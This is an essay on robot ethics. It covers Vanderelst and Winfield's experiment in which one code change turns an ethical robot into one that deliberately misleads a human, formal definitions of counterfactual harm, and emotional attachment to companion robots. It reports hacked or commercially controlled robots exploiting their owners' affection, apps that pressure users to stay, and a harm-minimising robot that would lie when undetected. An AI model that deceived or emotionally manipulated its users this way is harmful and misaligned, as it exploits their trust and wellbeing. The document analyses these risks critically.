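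About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted from the human's direction of movement which button she was heading for, and assumed that she would follow any pointing. It then scored each predicted outcome, for her and for itself, by the final distance *d* from the incorrect button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

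When distances are measured in metres, a person who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant chose the action with the best total score. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that calculates this total from the two scores.

| Version | Total score | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the incorrect button |
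| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | The human's score | Does not interfere | Waves and points to the correct button |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the incorrect button | Does nothing |

The competitive robot is the less troubling of the two altered versions. It needs information about which button is correct but not about what is good for the human, so anyone could build it without first building an ethical robot. The aggressive robot depends on the ethical robot's abilities, because it misleads the human by using the same prediction of how she will react and the same measure of her interests.

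This weakness is closely related to what makes a machine an explicit ethical agent. If a machine's choices depend on its stored principles, as ETHAN's choices depend on its ranking of concerns, anyone who can edit those principles can make it act on bad ones.

The experiment does not measure how likely such misuse is. No person took part, and the robot playing the human followed every suggestion. A real player would probably stop listening after losing a few times. People can also tamper with other safeguards, for example by taking the guard off a lawnmower. A mower without its guard endangers only people who get too close to the blade, whereas the aggressive robot selects whatever leaves its user worse off. A companion robot that had learned what comforts and upsets its owner could do much more damage than one that knows only about two buttons.

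Vanderelst and Winfield still advocate ethical robots. They considered having each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed, but thought this was unlikely to deter determined hackers or unethical designers. They concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. Cave and colleagues add that a corrupted machine might give persuasive moral explanations for its actions. They acknowledge that machines without ethical reasoning can also be corrupted, and that ethical reasoning might make some machines more resistant to corruption.

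Cave and colleagues also list risks that don't involve malice. A mistake that would be minor in one person can become serious when a manufacturer copies it into every robot it sells. Copying can also impose the programmers' values on people who reasonably hold different ones. A machine with sophisticated reasoning might also lead people to grant it moral status, and they could no longer use it merely as a tool.

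Where developers cannot manage these risks, Cave and colleagues suggest regulations that restrict automated moral reasoning to low-risk contexts. This would probably exclude the elder-care robot, for which the case for moral reasoning is among the strongest. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a stricter measure, a moratorium. Winfield called their demand premature in 2019 because the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes and nobody had begun to develop commercial ones. That objection is weaker now that engineers connect robots to language models that can reason about ethics.

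## What counts as harm, and what makes harm emotional

Someone has to define harm before a robot can weigh it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked which definition Scheutz was using. Scheutz wrote of "physical and/or emotional harm" and relied on examples. In one, a factory robot misunderstands a spoken command and the instructor gets angry. The anger in his voice makes the speech recogniser perform even worse, and the robot drives him crazy. A robot can hardly do anything without causing harm if every annoyance like this counts, but a definition limited to injuries would leave out much of the harm a companion robot can do to the person it lives with.

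### Worse off than otherwise

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treated harm as a setback to a person's interests. Most of the later debate concerns what the setback is measured against. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. The comparison is with the most similar course of events in which the event does not happen, not with her condition beforehand. A treatment that slows a worsening disease therefore does not harm her, although she ends up worse off than she began.

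Ben Bradley's best-known counterexample to the counterfactual comparative account of harm concerns omissions. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Bradley objects that "merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person". Hanna replies that Batman did harm Robin slightly. The Joker harmed Robin by getting Batman to change his mind, and the change of mind had the same effect on Robin whoever prompted it. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful only when they think it wrong or badly meant. Klocksiem responds differently in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*. According to Hanna, Klocksiem thinks that someone who changes his mind so easily would probably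 have kept the present anyway, so the recipient lost nothing.

Hanna's reply is consistent but awkward for Scheutz. It implies that a care robot harms its owner if it intends to play her a song and then saves its battery instead, whereas Scheutz's argument treats harm as urgent enough to justify a new kind of robot. Hanna holds that the account identifies harms without showing how much they matter, and he doubts that all of them matter much.

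The other standard problem is pre-emption, in which one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect. Bradley imagines Batman dropping dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Batman would have died anyway, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley found the two problems so serious that he recommended giving up the concept of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble". Hanna thinks pre-emption is less damaging, because an event can be harmful in one respect without being harmful overall. A reply to Hanna, also titled *Harm*, argues that his defence fails and that both problems arise because people judge harm using assumptions about wellbeing that the account leaves out. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* (Thieme, 2024) proposes to repair the account by comparing an act only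 with the alternatives relevant to the question at hand.

LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a newer objection from a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. Suppose a robot insults its owner. Whether she would otherwise have had a better day depends on what the robot would have said instead, and there may be no fact about that. This is less of a problem for engineers than for philosophers, because engineers can assign probabilities to the things the robot might have said.

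### Two formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula for automated decisions. Suppose an agent took action *a* in circumstances *x*, with outcome *y*. Let *ā* be a default action to compare it with, and let *y*\* range over the outcomes that the default might have had. *U* is the utility, or wellbeing, of the person affected. For a finite list of outcomes, the harm is:

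*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*ₐ̄ = *y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *Y*ₐ̄ is the outcome under the default action. The formula calculates how much better each possible default outcome would have been for the person and weights that loss by its probability. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero, so they cannot cancel the losses. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds the default's by its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

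Suppose ten people use a companion robot, and each has a wellbeing of 6 out of 10. Policy A would raise everyone to 8. Policy B would raise eight of them to 10 and drop the other two to 0. Average wellbeing is 8 under both policies, so a robot that maximises it could choose either. Compared with a default of leaving everyone at 6, A causes no harm and an average benefit of 2. Under B, two people lose 6 each and eight gain 4 each, so the average harm is 2 × 6/10 = 1.2 and the average benefit is 8 × 4/10 = 3.2. Benefit minus harm is 2 under both policies.

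To make a robot take the difference into account, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, *V* = *U* − *λh*, where *λ* sets how averse the robot is to causing harm. Any positive *λ* favours A. If A raised people only to 7.5, the robot would still choose it if *λ* was above 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. The penalty can matter in practice. In a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%, though this was a calculation, not a trial.

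Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, *d*, instead of a default action. An action *x* with outcome *o* harms a person if:

- (H1) *u*(*o*) < *d*. The outcome is worse for her than the default level.
- (H2) doing *x* rather than some alternative *x*′ caused *o* rather than some better outcome *o*′.

Their test for causation lets one change the action while keeping other facts as they actually were. This solves the heart attack case. The cannonball did not kill Batman, so if one keeps that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives.

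For "strict" harm, Beckers and colleagues add a third condition, H3, that *x*′ would not really have turned out worse. In one example, a self-driving car hits a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because carrying on would have injured him more badly. If those were the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he would have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and that option is included, the harm is strict, so the verdict depends on which alternatives are listed.

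In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure harm against an alternative outcome *o*′ as max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)), and take the largest result among the alternatives. Applied to the ten users, and assuming that the same two would always react badly to B, this gives the following average harms:

| Default level | Do nothing | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
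| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

When the default is 10, the eight people who could have had 10 under B each lose 2 under A. Their total loss is 16, the same as for the two people who get 0 under B but could have had 8 under A. A standard of perfect wellbeing therefore makes the two policies look equally harmful. Beckers and colleagues also warn against simply adding up harms because the total does not show whether they all fall on one identifiable group. If the two people who lose under B were the only two users with dementia, most people would think worse of B.

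The two definitions also disagree about a medical example. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, so Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10%, because half of those it kills would have recovered without treatment. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options and take being cured as the default, so Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them.

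Each group has a good objection to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that one can choose a different default for a doctor with a duty to treat. In their own counterexample, an officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper shoots the soldier, and a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. Beckers and colleagues' test holds fixed that the second sniper did not fire, so it counts the officer's inaction as a cause of the death, and so a harm, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. For a robot choosing between a few actions, Richens and colleagues' definition is easier to use, provided that someone has chosen the default with care.

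### Distress, damage, grief and wrongs nobody feels

These formulas use a number for wellbeing without specifying what goes into it, and none explicitly includes emotions. Emotional harm is a setback to the emotional or psychological part of wellbeing, whether the cause is a blow, a remark or a silence. People use the term for several things that the formulas treat quite differently.

The toddler's tears and the instructor's temper are examples of brief distress. Richens and colleagues quote the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who holds that causing someone "pain, mental or physical discomfort", among other things, harms them, so a few minutes of crying would count. A comparative account also counts such episodes, but as small, brief losses. Feinberg would not have counted most of them, since ten minutes of distress seldom sets back anything a person has a stake in.

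Lasting psychological damage, such as depression or a fear of being left alone, is harm on any of these accounts, and the kind the law most readily recognises. But it is hard to tell whether the robot caused it. An old man who becomes depressed in the year he gets a robot may also have lost his wife and given up driving, and applying the formulas requires an estimate of how he would have felt with the same losses and no robot.

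Grief can last as long as psychological damage, but it is a response to a loss and not necessarily a fault in the person who feels it. Suppose a robot distracted a widow so well that she hardly missed her husband. On a scale based only on her feelings, this would be a large benefit. Many people would think something had gone wrong, because she has still lost him and her grief was part of taking that in. If they are right, the main harm is the loss, and reducing her grief does not reduce the harm by the same amount.

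Some wrongs involve no bad feeling. Suppose a robot tells its owner every Sunday that her son has rung, when he has not, and she never finds out. If her wellbeing consists only of how her life feels to her, the robot has benefited her, but if it also includes her real relationship with her son, the robot may have harmed her by keeping her from ringing him. This is an example of the hidden assumptions about wellbeing criticised in the reply to Hanna. One could also say that the robot wronged her without harming her. In that case, a robot designed only to minimise harm would lie whenever it expected the lie to go undetected, and its designers would have to give it a separate norm against deception.

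### The doll, the withdrawn robot and the baseline

Suppose the toddler is at 6 until Scheutz's doll starts to cry, and then at 3 for ten minutes. The crying leaves her 3 points worse off than if the doll had stayed quiet. It may leave her only 2 points worse off than if she had no doll, because she would have been bored and at 5. As for her parents' decision to buy the doll, months of happy play probably outweigh the tears, so the purchase does her no overall harm. These answers do not conflict, because they bear on different decisions, such as whether parents should buy the doll and whether its designer should make it stop crying sooner.

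The baseline matters more when a company withdraws a comforting robot. Suppose a lonely woman's well-being is at 4 before the robot arrives and at 7 during the year she has it. When the company takes it back, she falls to 2 for three months and then returns to 4. During those three months, she is 5 points worse off than if she had kept the robot and 2 points worse off than if she had never had it. If a gradual withdrawal would have left her at 3, she is 1 point worse off because the company withdrew it abruptly.

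The woman gained 3 for twelve months and lost 2 for three months, so she is much better off overall. The company could use this as a good defence of giving her the robot, but it does not answer the complaint about taking it away.

Beckers and colleagues would ask which level of wellbeing is a reasonable default. In their example, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where diners almost always tip, but not one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Similarly, if the company sold the robot as a companion for life, 7 is a plausible default and the harm is 5. If it lent her the robot for a year and told her so, the default is closer to 4 and the harm is 2.

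Daniel Immerman's "Worse than Nothing Account" measures harm against something like doing nothing, which may seem a neutral baseline. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg argue that the account fails when an agent performs several actions at once. Robots often do this, for example when they talk while carrying a tray.

A default based on promises and expectations already contains a moral judgment, so a robot needs norms to choose a baseline before it can measure harm. Hanna would object that this moralises harm. He agrees with Bradley that a falling boulder harms a person just as much whether or not somebody pushed it. A robot could respect that point by calculating the harm against several baselines, but it would still need norms to determine which one matters.

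This gives Scheutz some support that he did not claim, though designers can often choose the baseline in advance. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) describes how to do this for software that helps an expert classify cases. The baseline is the expert working alone, so the software does harm only when it leads her to a mistake she would not have made by herself. The method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. One baseline is enough because the software has one job. A robot in a home may need several, because the right comparison for a medicine reminder is different from the right one for a friendship.

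### Distress that is not harm

Suppose a woman hates being reminded to take her insulin, and every reminder puts her in a bad mood for ten minutes. If she would otherwise have forgotten it and been ill by the evening, the reminder did her no overall harm. If she was already about to take it, the reminder made her slightly worse off with no benefit. So the same words in the same tone can be harmless or mildly harmful, and the robot has to estimate whether she would have remembered without them.

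An honest refusal is different because it may never make up for the distress. Suppose she asks the robot to read out her daughter's private letters and is hurt when it refuses. On Richens and colleagues' definition, the refusal causes zero harm if the default is that the letters stay private, because the robot has taken the default action. Without that default, the refusal counts as a harm because it deprives her of something she would have enjoyed, and the daughter's privacy has to outweigh that harm. The robot may refuse in either case, but if it gives harm extra weight, as the penalty *λ* does, counting refusals as harms will push it towards giving in to whoever gets upset.

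### What a robot could detect

Scheutz's example assumes that an elder-care robot can recognise excruciating pain from a face. Moor's substitute for empathy, a theory of human needs with behavioural signs, depends on how closely those signs match people's feelings. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors reviewed the research on faces and concluded that expressions are only loosely linked to emotions. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they usually don't scowl when angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. The meaning of an expression also varies with the situation and the culture.

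Software has improved greatly since 2019, but better image recognition does not remove this difficulty. Developers commonly train such systems on pictures that other people have labelled, so a perfect score means that the system's labels match those of onlookers, who may also be wrong about what the person feels. A robot in someone's home can use better evidence. It can learn that she goes quiet when she is upset, consider what has just happened, and ask her how she feels. Moor's suggestion is most plausible as a theory of one person's needs that the robot keeps correcting.

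Whether a robot has harmed its owner emotionally depends on how she would have felt otherwise, and even a perfect reading of her feelings would show only how she feels now. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has an investment with an uncertain return, and her AI assistant can add a guaranteed $10 to it. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never does so, and instead reduces or even cancels her investment, because it does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. A companion robot that simply minimised signs of distress would make the same mistake. If its owner sometimes cried after talking to her sister, it might stop putting the calls through.

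Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild assumptions, any goal defined only by circumstances, actions and outcomes can favour needlessly harmful actions once the environment changes in some way, even if the system retrains in the new environment. The theorem does not show that such changes are common, and what counts as harmful depends on the chosen default. Still, it is a reason to give a robot some model of what causes its owner's moods, as well as a way to read them.

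People who do not know they have been deceived do not show it on their faces. But in this case the robot can check what it told her against its own record of who rang on Sunday, so it does not need to read her expression.

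## Emotional harm from one-sided attachment to robots

A robot's owner may come to depend on it over months, which can harm her emotionally even if the robot never lies to her or upsets her. The robot cannot return her attachment, and Scheutz calls such one-sided emotional bonds "unidirectional". He described their dangers in a 2009 abstract, *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, and in a 2011 chapter with the same title for an MIT Press anthology on robot ethics.

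### Affection without a safeguard

Scheutz argues that people's social emotions evolved among creatures that had the same emotions. Someone who trusts a friend makes herself easy to exploit, but the friend would normally feel guilty about exploiting her. A robot that moves by itself and adapts its behaviour triggers these emotions too, because people make sense of what it does by ascribing intentions to it. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* (2012), Scheutz adds that this happens even with the Roomba, a simple robot vacuum. But the robot feels neither empathy nor guilt, so whoever controls it can take advantage of its owner's affection.

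In his example, a hacker takes over a personal robot and uses its special relationship with its owner to trick her into buying products he wants to promote. A human friend would probably feel too bad to do this, but the robot "will most likely not be capable of feeling bad about it".

The hacker is presumably capable of guilt, but that doesn't stop him. Human swindlers also exploit affection, so reciprocity is an imperfect safeguard even between people. The robot makes the swindle easier because the hacker does not have to win the owner's trust or even meet her. He can also use the same trick on every robot of that model.

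A manufacturer could exploit an owner's attachment without hacking the robot, since it already controls it. Sony's robot dog Aibo does some of its computing on Sony's servers, so owners must have a subscription. Literary Hub's *On What Emotional Attachment to Robots Might Mean for the Future* describes an offer in which the first three years were free and Sony had not yet announced the later price. By the end of those three years, an owner might love the dog enough to pay far more than the servers cost, and Sony could profit from this without deceiving her.

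Scheutz also holds that dependence can cause harm even when nobody exploits it. Lack of reciprocity is not enough to show this, because many one-sided attachments are harmless. Prescott and Robillard (2020) mention admiration for celebrities and the value people place on cars and wedding rings in *Are friends electric?*. An attachment to a robot becomes harmful if it leads the owner to neglect something better, or if she suffers when it ends.

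### How attached people become

People can become fond of machines that nobody designed to be lovable. Pacific Standard's *The Love Bot* describes an American colonel who stopped a test in Arizona in which explosions were blowing the legs off an insect-like robot one at a time. According to the physicist at the site, the colonel called the test "inhumane". Prescott and Robillard cite studies that found emotional attachment among owners of cleaning robots and soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots. In one such study, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel, some of whom described anger or sadness when a robot was destroyed. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Japan held a ceremony for Aibo robot dogs that were about to be dismantled, similar to the ceremonies priests there hold for dead pets.

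These cases support Scheutz's claim that simple robots trigger social emotions, but they don't show how strong or lasting those emotions are. A soldier may be angry about losing a robot because he needs it to deal with the next bomb.

Researchers also use the word "attachment" loosely. In developmental psychology, an attachment usually has four signs: a child stays close to a parent, goes to the parent for comfort, explores more confidently when the parent is near, and becomes distressed when they are apart. Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022), in *Examining attachment to robots*, would reserve the word for relationships with all four, according to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026). The 2026 paper distinguishes attachment from a social bond, which involves a selective preference for a particular partner. On this view, a woman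 who would willingly exchange her robot for an identical one has not bonded with it, however much she enjoys its company. Mitchell and Jeon reviewed studies of human-robot attachment in *Exploring Emotional Connections* and concluded that the questionnaires used measure factors associated with attachment but not attachment itself.

Scheutz's argument about exploitation still holds despite this criticism, since a hacker needs only the owner's trust. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve wellbeing, raised mainly emotional and psychological safety concerns rather than physical ones. One worried about people "giving away too much personal information" to a robot they trusted, but this was a concern about what might happen. Evidence that people depend on robots or grieve for them has to come from how people react when the robots are gone.

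### When the company switches the robot off

Moxie was a robot about the size of a small dog that talked with children and helped them practise social skills. It cost $799 and relied on a language model in the cloud, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. In late 2024, four years after the robot's release, its maker, Embodied, announced that it would soon close the servers. The company blamed a funding round that had fallen through at the last minute, Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die* reported. Parents had to explain to their children why their friend would soon stop talking.

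Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, describe social media videos of children sobbing and pleading with someone to save Moxie. They surveyed 72 people in the United States about who is responsible when a company breaks such a bond, and propose a framework for sharing that responsibility. They write that the trauma of losing a companion is "profoundly more severe" for children than for adults. The videos are good evidence that some children were very upset, but parents are more likely to post a video of a sobbing child than of one who is not upset, so the videos cannot show how common such distress was or how long it lasted.

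The comparison with adults relies partly on evidence from the chatbot Replika. In 2023 its maker removed the feature that allowed erotic conversations, and many users felt that a stranger had replaced their companion. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users mourned the earlier version. This evidence concerns a chatbot with no body, which the company changed but did not close down. It suggests that removing a feature can hurt users even when the product remains available.

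Other robots go out of use more gradually. Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed families four years after giving them a reading robot for their children and found that the robots had a long-term presence in some homes. Unlike Moxie's owners, a child may outgrow a robot, leave it on a shelf as she might a teddy bear, and let the bond fade at her own pace.

In *Rip Moxie*, a study of the shutdown, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) point out that companies carefully design the first weeks with a robot to build a bond but pay far less attention to how the bond will end. This seems right, and it suggests remedies that don't involve moral reasoning. A company could set money aside to keep the servers running for a fixed period after it stops selling the robot, or it could build a robot that works without servers. Embodied did release software that let technically able owners run Moxie from a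 computer at home, but families would have been better off with that option from the start.

An explicit ethical agent would not have solved the problem, because its reasoning would have stopped working when its voice did. Before the shutdown, it might have helped a particular child prepare to say goodbye, though a well-written script and a warning to the parents could do much of this. The company's decision to depend on servers it might be unable to afford affected the children more than any other decision.

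### Company, calm and loneliness

Attachment also brings, or at least accompanies, some benefits. Law and colleagues list more natural interaction with the robot, greater acceptance of it, companionship and wellbeing. Prescott and Robillard report that robots used at home instead of pets have reduced loneliness. A robot can also give autistic children an always-available partner for social practice, which Longreads (2026) says exhausted parents and overworked therapists cannot be. Its summary of an *MIT Technology Review* story also raises doubts about whether the approach works and what happens to the data.

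Controlled trials make it easier to separate a robot's effects from those of extra attention. In 2008 Marian Banks and colleagues compared weekly visits from a living dog, visits from an Aibo and no visits among 38 residents of long-term care homes. Loneliness fell in both groups that received visits. The residents became attached to the Aibo, but those who were more attached did not improve more. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest relationship between attachment and improvement. Still, it suggests that a robot might relieve loneliness even in people who are not strongly attached to it.

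A larger trial tested Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. Some residents spent fifteen minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, others spent the same time with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, and the rest received their usual care. Video recordings showed more pleasure and less agitation with the working robot than with usual care, although agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ. The working seal made residents look and talk more than the switched-off one did, but it had no clear advantage for mood or agitation.

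Much of Paro's value may therefore come from having something soft to hold. This would ease concerns about one-sided bonds, because a non-robotic plush seal cannot be used to solicit money from its owner or listen to her conversations. Greater engagement may still matter a great deal to someone who hardly speaks all day. Neither trial tested whether living with a robot for years reduces a person's contact with other people.

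The evidence on chatbots is less reassuring. In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, randomly assigning the type of conversation and whether the chatbot used text or a voice. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that when users said goodbye, companion apps often made them feel guilty or put other emotional pressure on them to stay. Scheutz feared something similar from hackers, but here the pressure comes from the product's own maker.

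AI toys put a chatbot into a physical body, so findings about chatbots apply to them more directly. In 2025 the American consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several and reported that some acted dismayed when the user had to leave. The group did not measure the effects on children, but a child who believes that her toy is sad may find it hard to put away.

*The Phenomenon of Attachment to ‘Social’ Robots* (2024), an opinion from the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, discusses chatbots and physical robots together as "social robots". The committee recognises possible benefits but is concerned about dependence, manipulation and withdrawal from other people. It also says that the effects of attachment are unknown. For physical robots, that is still a fair description of the long-term effects, but there is now good evidence of some short-term benefits.

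### Whether the comfort rests on a delusion

Some philosophers object to the comfort robots provide, even if it works. In 2002 Robert Sparrow argued that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about what it is. He considered this a morally deplorable kind of sentimentality and a violation of a weak duty to see the world accurately. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who writes that "simulated love is never love", makes a related objection. *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (Loh and Loh 2023) describes her as arguing that humanised robots deceive people both about having mental states and about offering a relationship.

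Sparrow's objection concerns the owner's own beliefs, so it could apply even if nobody deliberately deceived her. Turkle's objection fits the view that a good life includes real relationships with people. If that view is right, a robot could make its owner feel better even as her life got worse, as with the robot in the previous section that told its owner her son had called.

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that behaving like a friend can be enough to be one. Prescott and Robillard explain his view using Aristotle's three kinds of friend. A utility friend is useful, a pleasure friend is enjoyable, and a virtue friend shares one's values and wishes one well. Many philosophers accept that robots could be utility or pleasure friends but deny that they could be virtue friends. Danaher replies that people judge each other's friendship by behavior because they cannot see into each other's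 minds, so a robot that consistently met the same standard would be a virtue friend. He considers whether anyone can build such a robot a technical question.

Danaher's reply is a weaker defence of current robots than it might seem. People judge a friend by her behaviour partly because it is good evidence of her feelings. When they learn that someone was paid to be kind to them, they usually revise their opinion of the friendship, even if that person behaved perfectly. The owner of a companion robot already has a good explanation for its kindness that does not involve affection, which is that a company programmed it to be kind.

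Prescott and Robillard question Aristotle's standard. People value their relationships with animals, which are not their equals and do not share their values, and many relationships of care between humans are unequal too. Eva Weber-Guskar argues that a relationship with Replika cannot be comparable to one between humans, but that its lack of mutual emotion is no reason to reject every affective relationship with such a system. This is a good answer to the claim that one-sided relationships are always worthless. But a dog can be glad to see its owner, so the comparison with animals does not show that a relationship with something that feels nothing is equally good.

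Others reply that users are not fooled. Prescott and Robillard cite research in which people were more willing to credit robots with intentions than with experiences. Owners may talk to a robot as though it wants things while knowing that it feels nothing. In another study, children were more likely to rate the robot Zeno as "like a machine" when they saw its operator press a button on its chest than when the operator used a remote control. Their view of the robot depended partly on what its designers let them see. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, also discussed by Loh and Loh, regard anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in other things, as a useful tool for dealing with robots and not simply an error.

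People also cry at films without believing that the characters exist, so emotion alone does not prove that somebody has a false belief. Sparrow's argument is weaker for an owner who understands her robot and enjoys it anyway than for people who cannot easily understand what a robot is. Prescott and Robillard mention concern about young children and older adults with cognitive impairment who were unsure whether a robot was alive. Companies make companion robots partly for these groups, and the dementia trials cannot settle whether comforting them this way is acceptable.

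### Robots with feelings of their own

Scheutz proposes making the bond less one-sided. In 2009 he suggested that complex robots should have mechanisms for processing affect (emotions, moods and feelings), which could give them feelings about themselves and others. In his 2012 article, he explains why he thinks neither an unemotional robot nor one that convincingly fakes emotion would be adequate.

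A robot that shows no emotion still affects people, because they take its blank face for indifference. If a robot pretends to have emotions, it may get them wrong and upset people, or get them right and encourage one-sided bonds. A robot with genuine affect could take part in a two-way exchange, but it might also suffer. Scheutz calls this the "affect dilemma". He would accept the possible suffering of robots as the lesser evil, and thinks a robot's potential for "unrequited love" could help prevent large-scale abusive relationships.

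If the remedy works, the owner has a companion that cares whether she comes home, and both can be hurt when the company closes its servers. Human affection can be possessive, and a robot that enjoyed being with her might also have a reason to keep her from seeing her friends. Scheutz himself says that affective robots might develop affective disorders or have conflicting emotions.

Giving a robot something like guilt also does little to stop the hacker. Anyone who can take over a robot's speech may be able to switch off its guilt, just as changing one line of code reversed the ethical robot's behavior in Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment. Better security and a fixed rule against selling things to the owner would be more useful. If the hacker controlled only the robot's product recommendations, a robot with something like guilt might refuse to pass them on, but a robot that reasoned from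 a principle against exploiting people might also refuse.

Scheutz's proposal therefore differs from a demand for an explicit ethical agent. He says that affect is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical decisions, since a robot could reach such decisions by reasoning alone and not every affective evaluation is good. A robot might recoil from a person's distress without applying any principle. In Moor's terms, that reaction could be a very sophisticated designed reflex. No one yet knows how to give a robot feelings or how to tell whether it has them, so for now a robot built as Scheutz proposes may only be better at pretending to have them.

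### Reminders that nobody is there

Reminding people that the robot is a machine is much easier. The CNRS Ethics Committee endorses earlier recommendations to tell people when they are communicating with a robot, but one of its examples suggests that this may achieve little. SimSensei Kiosk is a virtual interviewer that looks like a young woman sitting across from the user. It says that it is a machine and not a psychologist, but contradicts this message by appearing distressed when the user is sad and delighted when he is happy.

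Beavers and Slattery (2017), in *On the Moral Implications and Restrictions Surrounding Affective Computing*, argue that machines need simulated emotions to deal with people on human terms. They also call this a fundamental deception, because people will find it hard to keep in mind that the machine has no such emotions. If so, a single notice on the box saying that the robot has no emotions will not be enough. However, the research on intentions and experiences suggests that most adults already know this and that their attachment does not depend on forgetting it.

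Reminders work best when they correct specific false beliefs. An owner who knows that her robot is a machine may not know that it sends her conversations to a company, or that the company earns money when she accepts the robot's suggestions. Telling her this when it matters could protect her more than telling her every morning that the robot has no feelings. Designers can program such notices without giving the robot any moral reasoning.

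Deciding when to remind someone can take more judgment. A woman with dementia who asks whether the seal loves her may find the answer distressing, then forget it and ask again. A fixed schedule of reminders would upset her repeatedly without helping her understand for long. Her carers could decide to turn the reminders off, so the robot would have to make the moral decision only if she lives alone with it.

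### A different kind of relationship

Law and colleagues recommend changing how people think of the relationship, to keep as many of the benefits of attachment as possible while reducing its risks. Besides one-sided bonds, they worry about deception, a robot's subconscious influence on people, and the milder problem that someone attached to a robot may not use it well. For example, an owner might stop sending her robot into a dirty cellar for fear it will get hurt.

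The metaphor people use for a robot may affect what they expect from it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson, who wants people to keep robots in their service, asks which metaphor is correct, both as a description of robots and as a guide to what to build and how to sell it. A robot sold as a "best friend" invites a different kind of trust from one sold as a talking calendar. Danaher's virtue friend would be a poor model for most products, since none of them yet meets that standard.

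Prescott and Robillard's discussion suggests how to build the new metaphor into the robot. They note that current robots often talk much better than they understand, which confuses people, and that designers can reduce the mismatch by making robots talk less. People may also expect less of an animal-like robot than of a humanoid one. Prescott and Robillard consider relationships that are intense, emotional or unequal in the robot's favour ethically riskier than superficial, task-centred ones. A designer could therefore reduce the risk by making conversations easy to end and never having the robot ask its owner to stay.

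Giving robots a new metaphor is mostly a matter of product design, and companies could start immediately, but it may not prevent attachment. Some people became attached to Roombas, which were presented as household appliances, and some soldiers became attached to bomb-disposal robots that they knew were tools. Scheutz doubts that designers can avoid pressing what he calls people's "Darwinian buttons", although pressing them less often would still help. A new metaphor may also remove some of the benefit. An isolated man who values his robot because it feels like company may stop using a version that behaves like a calendar.

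### Harm that builds up gradually

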